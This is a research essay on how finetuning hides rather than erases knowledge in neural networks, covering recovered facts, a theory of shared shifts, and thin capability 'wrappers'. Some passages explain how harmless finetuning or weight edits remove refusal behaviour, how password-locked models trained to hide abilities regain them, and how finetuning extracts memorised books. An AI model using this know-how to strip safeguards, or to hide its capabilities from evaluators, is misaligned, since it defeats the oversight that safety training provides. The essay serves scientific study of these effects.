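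Some of that 65 per cent may not come from memory, because later groups can teach features that help with earlier ones. When the examples arrived as a stream, the network got only 19 per cent on the first group just after learning it, yet a probe at the end of the sequence got 40 per cent. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports the same ambiguity. A network that scored zero on its first task regained 76 per cent of its original accuracy with a new readout. But probes on its early layers did better than the whole network ever had, so part of the available information was new.

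*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, which a new readout can repair, from deep forgetting, which it cannot. Keeping a small sample of old images in training prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting persisted until the sample approached the size of the full old dataset. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting even with very few old images.

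Their theory also describes how features can disappear. Without old data, the average features of forgotten classes lose their component in the directions that separate the current classes. The part that remains lies outside those directions. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights, multiplies this part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The model trained on biographies was finetuned with η = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01. If the same rule held for that model, 62,500 steps would shrink the remaining part by only about 0.3 per cent. Small learning rates may be one reason why so much survives finetuning.

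### Where forgetting proved real

Some information in these experiments was actually lost. After 150 steps, the biography model could recover nearly all of the held-out answers, but by the end of training it could not recover about 4 per cent of them. In Davari and colleagues' classifier, the probe scored 65 per cent, well below the original 82. Lanzillotta and colleagues found high levels of deep forgetting when the classes stayed the same but the kind of image changed. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear remapping of the features restored much of what probes had lost, but it restored less as more tasks followed, which suggests that the misplaced information was gradually being erased.

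Models taught new facts in sequence also showed long declines in accuracy on earlier facts, without a rebound. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct ten batches of 1,000 facts, its accuracy on the first batch fell from nearly 100 to 21 per cent. The much smaller Pythia-410M fell from nearly 100 to 34 per cent on its first batch after learning a second, and ended at 8 per cent. These declines could still partly reflect facts that the models store but cannot access, since a fact can stay inaccessible for as long as training continues. But freezing layers helped much less here. Freezing one layer after the first batch raised the larger model's average accuracy from 62 to 71 per cent, while freezing three lowered it to 56.

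## Old facts that collapse and return while only new facts are trained

In Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, the old answers came back only after retraining on some of the old questions, but old answers sometimes return without it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained small models on biographies of thousands of invented people, then switched them to biographies of new people. Recall of the first group collapsed within about a hundred steps. In related runs at small learning rates, it sometimes improved again later, although the training data no longer mentioned anyone from that group. The paper calls this intriguing but does not explain it.

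After a change of task, a network's performance on the old task often drops and then recovers, a pattern called the stability gap. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that this happens even when all the old data stay in training, in which case the network may simply be relearning them. Palit and colleagues, however, kept every old fact out of the finetuning data and still saw recall return, and they worked out a mechanism for it.

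### Two groups of people with different answers

Like Zheng and colleagues, Palit and colleagues invented people with six attributes each. Each attribute had between 127 and 221 possible values, and they split these at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A were given values from the first half, and the 2,000 in set B from the second. If Boston was in the first half, for example, some people in A came from Boston but nobody in B did.

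A small transformer learned A and B together until it recalled every fact. The researchers then finetuned it on 500 new people without mixing in any old examples (no replay). The new people in one run (set C) had answers from both A's and B's halves, while those in another run (set B′) had answers only from B's half.

Finetuning on C caused slow, steady forgetting of both old sets. Finetuning on B′ hardly affected B at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

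- **Collapse:** recall fell to 12 per cent in about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
- **Recovery:** part of it returned as the model learned the rest of them.
- **Erosion:** recall then declined slowly, and stood at 29 per cent after 1,200 steps.

This transformer had only attention layers. In a version that also had the usual feedforward layers, recall of A fell to 53 per cent at step 30, recovered to 93 per cent and then declined to 75 per cent.

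At the lowest point of the collapse, the attention-only model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86 per cent of A's facts, compared with less than 2 per cent for guessing. The model had kept most of the information that distinguished one person in A from another, but it now ranked answers from B's half higher.

### A memory made of two matrices

To explain this, Palit and colleagues reduced factual recall to a very small network. Each fact i has a key, which represents the subject and the question, and the network must turn the key into the right answer. The keys are

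kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a vector of length 1 that all the keys share, and eᵢ is a random vector of length 1 that belongs to fact i alone. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Keys in a language model should share something too, because all questions about where people were born look much alike.

The first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. RMS normalisation, which many language models use, then rescales this state to a fixed length of √d, where d is its number of dimensions. The second matrix, the readout W₂, gives each possible answer a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the simulations, d was 128, α was 0.5, each set had 128 facts, and the 32 possible answers were split into halves of 16.

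This network went through the same three phases, and needed each of its ingredients to do so. When the keys had little in common, or the new answers came from both halves, the network only forgot gradually. Without normalisation, A collapsed and never recovered.

### Why the old states move together

Let δ_b be the error of a new fact b, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. With n new facts and learning rate η, a gradient step changes W₁ by −(η/n) Σ_b δ_b k_bᵀ. An old fact a is not in the training data, but its state is W₁k_a, so it moves whenever W₁ does:

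Δh_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

Each new error therefore reaches the old state in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap comes almost entirely from μ and is close to α. With the values above, most overlaps lie between 0.35 and 0.65. The deviations from α differ in sign and largely cancel, which leaves

Δh_a ≈ −ηα δ̄

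where δ̄ is the mean error of the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on a, so every old state makes the same move. In the simulations this approximation was within 16 per cent of the true movement until the end of the collapse.

The move is large only if the errors on the new facts push the network in the same direction. Suppose the network initially gives each of the 32 answers an average probability of 1/32 for the new people. If the new facts use the 16 answers in B's half equally often, each of those answers is correct 1/16 of the time. Training then has to raise the average probability of each answer in B's half by 1/32 and lower that of each answer in A's half by 1/32. All the new facts contribute to this push, whereas the pushes toward particular answers within B's half differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel. For set C, each of the 32 answers is correct 1/32 of the time, so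 the average push is zero.

The network also learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns the facts themselves. The error they share enters every state with weight α = 0.5, while the error specific to one fact enters that fact's state with weight 1/n = 1/128. The network can therefore learn which half the new answers are in long before it learns the answers, and A collapses in the meantime.

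### Why A disappears while B survives

If we ignore normalisation, moving all the old states by the same amount changes each answer's score by the same amount for every old fact. Suppose the correct answer to a fact from A scores 10, the best rival in A's half scores 6, and the best in B's half scores 7. If the shift adds 4 to every score in B's half, the rival there wins by 11 to 10, although the correct answer still leads its own half by 4 points. For a fact from B, the correct answer and its closest rivals all gain 4, so the winner stays the same.

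The simulations closely matched this picture. When accuracy on A's facts was lowest, the small network got 17 per cent of them right and gave an answer from B's half for 82 per cent. But among the answers in A's half, it ranked the correct one highest for 93 per cent of A's facts.

Similarly, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that in image classifiers, the gap between what a network's features retained and what its outputs showed was much smaller when each task had its own output layer. With separate layers, old classes compete only with each other, as A's answers do when the model ranks them within their own half.

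Normalisation makes the collapse worse. It holds each state at a fixed length, so as the shared part grows, the part that identifies the fact shrinks. In the simulations, that part shrank by about a third.

### How training withdraws the shift

Normalisation also makes the recovery possible. Let s be the distance that the states have moved in the shared direction, and let σ be the size of the part of a new fact's state that is specific to that fact. Two further quantities measure how much each part helps with the new facts. The shared margin, γ_sh, is the score that the shared direction gives to the correct answer, minus the average score it gives to the answers the network currently predicts. The individual margin, γ_ind, is the same difference for the fact-specific part. If s and σ are the same for all the new facts, then

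ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Everything outside the first bracket is positive, so the sign of σγ_sh − sγ_ind determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

When finetuning begins, γ_sh is positive because moving toward B's half improves predictions for the new people. The shift starts to grow, but γ_sh soon falls almost to zero because the shared direction cannot help choose an answer within that half. At this stage γ_ind is negative because the network confidently gives wrong answers about people it has never seen.

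With α = 0.5, d = 128, σ = 1, s = 1 and γ_sh = 0, a γ_ind of −2 makes the bracket 0 − 1 × (−2) = 2 and ds/dt +4. The shift keeps growing because a larger shared part shrinks the fact-specific parts, which point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts and γ_ind is +2, the bracket is −2 and ds/dt is −4. The fact-specific parts now point to correct answers, and the shift is shrinking them, so training on the new facts reduces the shift. The old states move back along with the new ones, and the network can give A's answers again.

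Without normalisation, the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that can reverse the shift. A fuller version, which lets s and σ differ between facts, predicted the measured shift to within 1 per cent of its range.

If this is right, the end of the collapse should depend on how well the model has learned the new facts, however many steps that takes. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the attention-only transformer, which moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100. Accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed between 36 and 44 per cent. With only 125 new people, however, the lowest point came when accuracy on the new facts had already reached 89 per cent. Accuracy is therefore only a rough substitute for the individual margin. In the small network, the shift peaked when that margin changed sign, however many new facts there were.

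The theory is less useful for predicting how deep the collapse will be. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, but in these equations the learning rate only changes how fast everything happens.

### Why some of the loss is permanent

Training reverses the shift more and more weakly as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The readout also learns to favour the new answers, and nothing reverses that. When the researchers froze the small network's readout, recall of A recovered to 61 per cent instead of 56.

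Erosion comes from the overlaps that are not exactly α, which also move each old state individually toward the answers of the new facts whose keys are most similar to its own. When the small network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer to a random one. No term in the equations reverses these movements. Luo and colleagues attributed the slow loss in their experiment to accumulated noise, whereas this loss comes from interference between particular facts.

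Preventing the collapse did not reduce the erosion. When the researchers removed the shared part of the update at every training step, A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45 per cent of A, compared with 51 per cent under ordinary training.

Replaying a few old facts had a similarly uneven effect. Mixing 16 of A's 128 facts into the training data raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 per cent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 per cent. Practice on some facts corrects the error that all the facts share, as it probably did in Hinton and Plaut's network, but it does little to repair damage specific to the others.

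### Removing the shift from trained models

In the attention-only transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how finetuning had changed the answer scores for each fact in A, and averaged the change over all facts about the same attribute. Subtracting this average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the version with feedforward layers, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53 to 99 per cent. A single average for each attribute cannot contain the birthplaces of 2,000 people, so the model must still have been storing them.

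When only the average change was kept, the old facts still collapsed, but less severely, and then recovered. The average change apparently brings many facts close to failing, and small changes specific to each fact then make them fail.

The researchers also found that, in the attention-only model, the weights that determine what information attention passes on accounted for 84 per cent of the shift, and those that determine which tokens the model attends to accounted for 11 per cent. *How do language models learn facts?* had similarly found that attention patterns barely changed while old facts collapsed.

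The next test used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, which recalled 87 per cent of 422 real facts. The researchers finetuned it separately on two sets of new facts. One set gave 250 invented people a randomly chosen employer, birth city, citizenship and language each. The other gave the manufacturers of real products, which the model could not already recall. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

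Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93 per cent, then collapsed. The initial gains all came from questions where the model had already ranked the correct answer above other possible answers but had produced text that was not an answer. Finetuning on plainly stated facts made it more likely to give an answer.

The researchers then subtracted either the strongest direction of the change to each of 112 weight matrices or a random direction of equal size. The strongest direction held about 15 per cent of the squared size of a typical change.

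| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The random control is weak, because a model's states vary so little along most random directions that removing one should hardly matter. Removing the second or third strongest direction would have been a stronger one. At step 400, the edit also reduced recall of the new facts, from 90 to 40 per cent for the invented people and from 100 to 66 per cent for the products.

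No stage of ordinary finetuning matched the edited model's combination of old and new knowledge, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in finetuning. Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that knew equally many of the new product facts. When both knew 34 per cent of them, the edited model recalled 88 per cent of the old facts and the unedited one 73 per cent.

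### Arbitrary people and real products

Recall of the old facts recovered only during finetuning on the invented people, and at step 400 it was still far below its starting point. During finetuning on the products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. But the edit reversed most of the loss in both cases, so the model still had much of the old knowledge.

Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a name suggests about the answer. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the shared direction stops helping once the model favours the right group of answers. A product's name often suggests what kind of company makes it, as a car model's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping and γ_sh stays positive.

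In the equation, a positive shared margin γ_sh stops the shift s from disappearing. When γ_ind is also positive, s settles where the bracket is zero, at s = σγ_sh/γ_ind. With γ_ind = 2, the shift is 0.05σ for a shared margin of 0.1 and 0.5σ for a shared margin of 1.

The model also learned the facts about products faster, recalling 46 per cent of them at step 80, compared with 3 per cent of the facts about people. The regularities that help a model generalise across new facts may also keep old ones hidden. If so, recovery without replay should be uncommon, since most useful finetuning data contain such regularities. This explanation is tentative because the two sets differed in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

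### How common such shifts are

Evidence for the collapse is broader than evidence for the recovery. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured how finetuning changed the internal states of 18 language models on 17 tasks. The change for each input pointed in nearly the same direction as the average change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Adapters with random weights gave 0.84, so that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The part of a trained adapter's output common to all inputs was enough for 85 per cent of the improvement on the tasks, which is a stronger result. Removing that part still left 61 per cent of the improvement, so the models did not depend on it entirely.

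Those measurements used inputs from the new tasks, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports a constant shift on unrelated web text, across models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Removing this shift made the models better on unrelated text and worse on the finetuning data, much as the edit did in OLMo. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a similar edit to LLaMA2-7B, in which scaling down the strong new directions that finetuning had added to the weights reduced forgetting and barely changed accuracy on the new task.

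Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derived a more general form of the argument about overlapping keys. If a network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, and trains on a new task until it fits, its old outputs change by

Δf_A = −K_AB K_BB⁻¹ r_B

Here r_B is the initial error on the new task, K_AB measures the overlap between old and new inputs, and K_BB measures the overlaps among the new inputs. In small image classifiers, between one and six directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the change in old outputs. The formula gives only the final change, so it cannot describe a collapse that reverses during training.

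Forgetting can also have a common direction and still resist this kind of repair. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained several models, including OLMo 2 1B, on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and computer code. Much of the damage was in the readout, which has a row of weights for each token. A token that never appears in the new text receives a small downward push at every step. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each weight's update according to the typical size of its gradient, which turns small but consistent pushes into full-sized steps.

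Removing the shared drift of these rows after training recovered less than 5 per cent of the forgetting, and only 0.7 per cent in OLMo. Han and colleagues found that other changes in the same rows had compensated for the drift. Training length probably doesn't explain the contrast with the fact experiment, whose 400 steps covered about 13 million tokens. In another of the Korean runs, an edit after 6.7 million tokens recovered only 1.7 per cent. Where the shift occurs may matter more, since Palit and colleagues left the readout alone and edited the layers beneath it.

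An older result also fits their account poorly. They had to deliberately give A and B separate answers, because new and old people in ordinary synthetic biographies share the same pool of answers. The theory predicts gradual forgetting when answers are shared, but *How do language models learn facts?* reports a rapid collapse with ordinary biographies. Its models had learned 64,000 people instead of 4,000, so interference between individual facts may have been much stronger.

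### From facts to dispositions

The reasoning about shared keys may extend to behaviour. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, finetuned four models on sensible advice to keep or share data, such as research data that others might need to reproduce a result. The models then gave similar advice about private user data, and their rate of harmful answers to such questions rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent. The models' internal states for the two kinds of question were similar before finetuning, and finetuning shifted them in similar directions. Adding the average shift for the research questions to the original model's states also produced harmful answers about privacy. However, this was a newly trained behaviour spreading to the wrong context, not an old behaviour returning.

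The rebounds on the TRACE benchmark also differ in that an old skill came back when training moved on to a different task. The new task might cancel a shift left by the previous one if it pushes the states in another direction. Palit and colleagues did not test this.

Dispositions are harder to fit into the theory. A's facts survived the collapse because the differences between their internal states survived, and the model could still rank A's answers correctly among themselves. A tendency to refuse harmful requests may not depend on such differences. If it consists mainly of a direction that many states share, a shift common to those states could remove the tendency itself, and there would be no ranking to test.

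## Capabilities covered by a thin learned layer in small transformers

A common shift can prevent a model from accessing its old facts, but it does not explain how finetuning might hide a skill. Jain and colleagues studied how skills might be hidden, using transformers small enough that they knew exactly which skills each model had before finetuning. They describe finetuning as adding a wrapper, or gate, g to an intact capability f.

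A model counts here as having a capability if a linear readout from any of its layers would give the right answers. A model that always answers wrongly can therefore still have the capability, and the practical concern is how easily the model can start using it again.

### Learning to count a different letter

Jain and colleagues used two kinds of model. They made the first with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program counted how often the letter a appeared in a string, so the model could count a's without any training. For the second kind, they trained transformers with about three million weights from scratch on strings generated by a formal grammar. Each string came with a label for the task, such as counting, and another for the letter to count.

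They then finetuned both kinds of model to count b's. In some of the finetuning data for the trained models, every string had exactly one more b than it had a's. A model that could already count a's could get the right answer by using f to count the a's and g to add one.

One of the trained models had seen almost no questions about b in pretraining. After 10,000 steps of finetuning on strings with one more b than a, it always gave the right number of b's for such strings and always gave the wrong number for ordinary ones. It had learned to count the a's and add one, and could not count b's. Its accuracy at counting a's also fell from 100 to 17.5 per cent, probably because it often added one to those counts too.

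Jain and colleagues call a capability strongly relevant to a new task if it helps with the task in general, and weakly relevant if it helps only with examples like those in the finetuning data, as it does here. Finetuning did not always hide the old skill. A model still counted a's with 97.5 per cent accuracy after the same number of steps when its pretraining had included many questions about b and the finetuning strings did not allow the shortcut.

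### Reading the old count and removing the wrapper

Jain and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of each block of the finetuned models to test whether the hidden skill was still present. In most cases, the probes recovered the number of a's about as well as they did from the original model. The probes did worse when the old skill was only weakly relevant and finetuning had used a higher learning rate.

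A probe cannot show that a model can use the information, so the researchers also tried deleting the wrapper. They calculated which neurons most increased the loss on counting a's and removed them. In models finetuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and made the models worse at the new task. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60 points. The model still gave a variety of answers afterwards, so the gain did not come from repeating a common number.

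The researchers used the old task to choose which neurons to delete, so some improvement on that task was expected. But deleting a few neurons is very unlikely to create the ability to count, so the improvement is the best evidence that the original counter was still there.

### How many steps revival took

The researchers then retrained the finetuned models to count a's. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had learned to count b's but never a's. This model is a good control because it could already count.

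| Model | Steps needed to count a's well |
|---|---|
| Old skill strongly relevant to the finetuning task | 100 to 1,000 |
| Old skill weakly relevant to the finetuning task | About 3,000 |
| Never learned to count a's | About 4,500 |

Ebbinghaus's measure gives a saving of about a third when the old skill was weakly relevant, and 78 to 98 per cent when it was strongly relevant. The smaller figure is more informative about wrappers because the clearest wrappers appeared in the weakly relevant case. The step counts somewhat understate the difference, since the control succeeded only at the higher of the two learning rates. But the fastest revival still took about 100 steps, or 9,600 strings, which is more than the "few gradient steps" in the paper's abstract.

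In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to give the number of b's whenever the question asked for the number of a's. This is closer to safety training because it targets the old behaviour directly. The models relearned the correct answers about as quickly as models given ordinary finetuning, and faster than the controls.

Some finetuning did destroy the skill. A compiled model recovered after finetuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but not after 0.1. The trained models recovered even after finetuning at the highest rate the researchers tried on them, a tenth of their pretraining rate.

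### Children's stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with a more realistic model, which had 91 million weights and wrote short children's stories to order. An order could ask for features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. They finetuned the model in three ways to stop it writing twists:

- They removed all stories with twists from the training data.
- They also added requests for a twist to stories that had none.
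- Instead of adding such requests at random, they replaced requests for foreshadowing with requests for a twist.

They then trained each model on stories with twists, along with a control whose pretraining data had contained none. Two of the models, which differed in learning rate, had been finetuned on stories without twists to which requests for twists had been added. These two and the control started with twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 300 steps, the two models had reached 69 and 81 per cent and the control 44 per cent, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The other finetuned models had a head start, as 31 to 69 per cent of their stories still had twists before this retraining.

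These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about sixteen stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the finetuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

### What "superficially unrelated" means

In their abstract, Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by finetuning it on a "superficially unrelated" task. Their experiments don't test this, because the models were finetuned on the same abilities they recovered, such as counting a's or writing stories with twists.

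The warning is an inference from the finding that a hidden capability returns quickly when further training makes it useful. A "superficially unrelated" task must therefore be one that looks different but still benefits from the hidden capability. For example, a model that no longer counts a's might recover the skill while learning to tell whether a string has more a's than c's. If the hidden capability doesn't help with the new task, the experiments give no reason to expect it to return.

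The retraining taught the hidden skill directly, so the evidence that the skill was revived rather than relearned depends on the comparison with the controls. The biography experiment provides stronger evidence of stored knowledge because it tested held-out answers.

### Safety training in an artificial language

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used a similar approach to study refusals. They started from the premise that neither the action in a request nor its object is enough on its own to make the request harmful. For example, a request to design a bomb is harmful, but requests to design a bicycle or describe the history of bombs are not.

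In the researchers' artificial language, the objects were strings of 15 to 25 tokens from a formal grammar, and the actions were functions that replace each token with another. A small transformer learned to apply two functions in turn to each string. The researchers then labelled some combinations of functions and strings unsafe, and trained the model to refuse these by repeating a single token. After training with each of three methods, the model answered more than 98 per cent of safe inputs correctly and refused more than 99 per cent of unsafe ones.

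After this training, the model's internal states formed two clusters, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs, most clearly in the later layers. To find out why, Jain and colleagues examined the feedforward (MLP) layers in the last two blocks. They subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it, which gives a matrix ΔW. Its effect on an internal state a is

ΔWa = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ

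Here each vᵢ is a direction that determines which inputs the change affects, uᵢ is the direction in which the change moves the layer's output, and σᵢ is the strength of that movement. The states of unsafe inputs had large components along the first few vᵢ, while those of safe inputs had almost none. Safety training therefore changed the layer's response to unsafe inputs but barely changed its response to safe ones.

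The directions uᵢ were also nearly perpendicular to everything the original layer could produce, so unsafe inputs gained a component that safe inputs lacked. This is the condition WᵀΔW = 0 from Zheng and colleagues' theory, under which the layer's old output remains alongside the new part. The layer's shape partly explains this result. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so its original outputs fill at most a quarter of the dimensions, and even a random direction would lie mostly outside them. However, further training on ordinary instructions produced a less perpendicular change, so safety training did have a distinctive effect.

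With one training method, a single direction accounted for 62 per cent of the variance among the states of unsafe inputs, compared with 12 per cent for safe ones. The task's design makes this more likely, because every unsafe input has the same correct answer.

The researchers then added different multiples of ΔW to the original weights to test whether it caused the separation. The clusters moved further apart as the multiple rose from zero to one. Multiples above one made refusals harder to circumvent in the model with the weakest safety training, without harming its answers to safe inputs.

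### The same geometry in Llama

To check these results in real models, Jain and colleagues compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their safety-trained chat versions. They wrote about 50 requests that paired an action with an object, then used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests. The chat models separated the safe and unsafe requests into clusters. The original Llama-2 did not, so wording alone cannot explain the clusters.

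In Llama-2, the weight changes were again largely perpendicular to the original layers' outputs. Finetuning had also changed the internal states more for unsafe requests than for safe ones, especially in later layers. But the chat version had been trained to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and no version with only the instruction training was publicly available, so some of the changes may be unrelated to safety. The researchers also did not finetune the chat models further, so they could not observe what happens to a gate when refusals disappear.

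### One gate or many

A gate can explain fast revival, but it explains broad revival only if one gate covers many behaviours. Training that opens the gate for one behaviour should then revive the others at about the same time. If each behaviour has its own gate, training on one should leave the rest suppressed.

The counting experiments suggest that a gate can be very narrow, blocking a skill under one task label but not under others. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues gave the counting task three labels during pretraining. They used one label for all the letters and the other two only for the letter a. They then finetuned the model to count b's under the shared label. The model could no longer count a's under that label, but it still counted them perfectly under the other two, provided it had seen enough questions about b in pretraining.

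In the artificial safety training, by contrast, a few directions covered many combinations of functions and strings. The model had learned to refuse all of them together and in the same way, which probably encouraged it to use one gate.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) found that models trained to hide their abilities could regain them across several domains after training on only one. Training on a domain where nothing had been hidden restored little. This fits the idea that the hidden abilities share a gate, which opens only when training makes one of them useful. Such a gate would not explain why harmless finetuning brings back harmful behaviour.

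The geometry of the safety gate makes this harder to explain. Suppose that the gate consists of a single term σuvᵀ, and that harmless inputs have no component along v. A gradient step on a harmless input with state a changes the layer's weights by −ηδaᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This changes the layer's response to the direction v by

−ηδ(a·v) = 0

The gate therefore stays unchanged. The step can still affect a harmful request with state h, because it changes the output for h by −ηδ(a·h), and harmful and harmless requests have much in common. Suppose a refusal scores 2 points more than an answer, and the gate contributes 5 points to the refusal. If harmless finetuning adds 3 points to answering for every request, this common shift overrides the gate, and the model answers even though the gate still contributes its 5 points. In real networks,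 finetuning also changes the layers below and can alter which inputs activate the gate.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that finetuning can bring back a suppressed behaviour without reversing the change that suppressed it. They suppressed refusal in five chat models by editing the weights to remove or weaken the activation direction associated with it, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. Ordinary finetuning raised the rate to 61 per cent but restored only 0.4 per cent of what the edit had removed.

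That figure alone is weak evidence, because finetuning usually changes weights only slightly. But the changes that finetuning made along the refusal direction also barely resembled the weights that the edit had removed (average cosine similarity 0.07), so the models were apparently refusing in a different way.

About 0.1 per cent of the finetuning examples were refusals, so finetuning directly trained some of the behaviour that returned. When Glass and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on a different dataset, with no written refusals to imitate, the refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent.

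## Memorised books that return after finetuning on one author

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. These models, which reproduced books by authors other than the one they were finetuned on, were far larger than the models that counted letters.

The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each in about half as many words, keeping events in order. They then finetuned the models to turn the summaries back into the original text. For 15 of the authors, they trained a model on some of the author's books and tested it on another. For the other 32, they trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami, which supplied about 5,700 excerpts. In each test, the model received summaries of a book that was not in the finetuning data and made 100 attempts at each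 excerpt.

### How the coverage score works

The main score, bmc@5, is the percentage of a book's words that the model reproduced in any attempt as part of a run of at least five consecutive words. Words don't count if they belong to a run of five or more that also appears in the prompt.

Suppose that a book consists of this 20-word sentence:

> The ferry was late again, so Nora sat on the harbour wall and counted the gulls until it was dark.

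The summary in the prompt is "Waiting for a late ferry, Nora watched the gulls until it was dark", and the model makes three attempts:

- **"Nora sat on the harbour wall with her coat buttoned."** The first six words match the book, so they count.
- **"The ferry was late again that night."** The first five words match, so they count too.
- **"She counted the gulls until it was dark."** Seven words match, but the last six are also in the summary. Removing them leaves one word, which is too short to count.

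The attempts cover 11 of the 20 words, so the score is 55.

### How much text came back

Before finetuning, GPT-4o scored 7.36 on average and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After finetuning on Murakami alone, the three models averaged 48.54 on the 51 books by other authors. GPT-4o scored 91.9 on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 85.9 on Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight*, and the longest copied passage in any single attempt exceeded 460 words.

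The models averaged only 35.24 when they had trained on the test author's own books. But the two groups of test books differed, so this doesn't mean that training on Murakami helps models recall other writers' books better than training on those writers' own work does. The models recalled popular books best (the rank correlation between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70), and the Murakami test included many bestsellers.

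Most of the coverage came from short phrases. In the Murakami test, 76.6 per cent of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent in runs of 50 or more. In a book with average coverage, those long runs make up roughly 3 per cent of the text. A few books had far more of their text reproduced in long runs. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

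Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five-word matches are not valid evidence of memorisation. Researchers usually require matches of about 37 words. A hundred attempts at every excerpt also produce about a hundred times as much text as the book contains, which gives common phrases many chances to match. The summaries can also supply the wording. In the invented example, a model that had never seen the book could turn "a late ferry" into "The ferry was late again", and this would still count towards the score. Cooper found 24 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20 and 51 per cent but no run longer than 20 words within a single attempt at the matching excerpt. Cooper nevertheless accepts that the long runs are genuine recall.

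Liu and colleagues report two checks on the score, but neither fully answers this objection. In the first, they compared books with the finetuned models' attempts at unrelated books, and the average score was 11.1. That is far below 48.54, so chance alone cannot explain the result. But it is higher than the 7.36 that GPT-4o scored before finetuning, when given the correct summaries, so part of the rise probably comes from the models writing more like novelists. The check also can't measure how much the summaries give away, because those attempts used summaries of other books.

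In the second check, the overlap between a summary and its excerpt barely predicted how much the model recalled, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.09. But this check measured recall by the longest matching run, which gives little information about shorter runs. As a better control, Cooper suggests repeating the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

Liu and colleagues argue that such recall weakens the fair-use defence in copyright cases, because courts have given weight to safeguards against copying. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a book only if the text is easy to extract.

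### Where the recall disappeared

The results so far don't show which stage of training had hidden the books. Llama-3.1-405B is useful here because its developer, Meta, released it both before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Liu and colleagues tested the same books at each stage:

| Stage of Llama-3.1-405B | Coverage (bmc@5) |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | Up to 92.0 |
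| After instruction tuning | 10.5 to 24.5 |
| After further finetuning on Murakami | 49.7 to 80.3 |

The scores after instruction tuning are not far above the 11.1 expected by chance, so someone who tested only that model might have concluded that it had memorised little. Finetuning on Murakami in English also brought back text from two French novels.

Other work confirms that pretraining can store whole books. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of each of 200 books was stored in a range of models that had not been trained as chatbots. The amount varied greatly between models and books, but in extreme cases a model could generate an entire book almost word for word.

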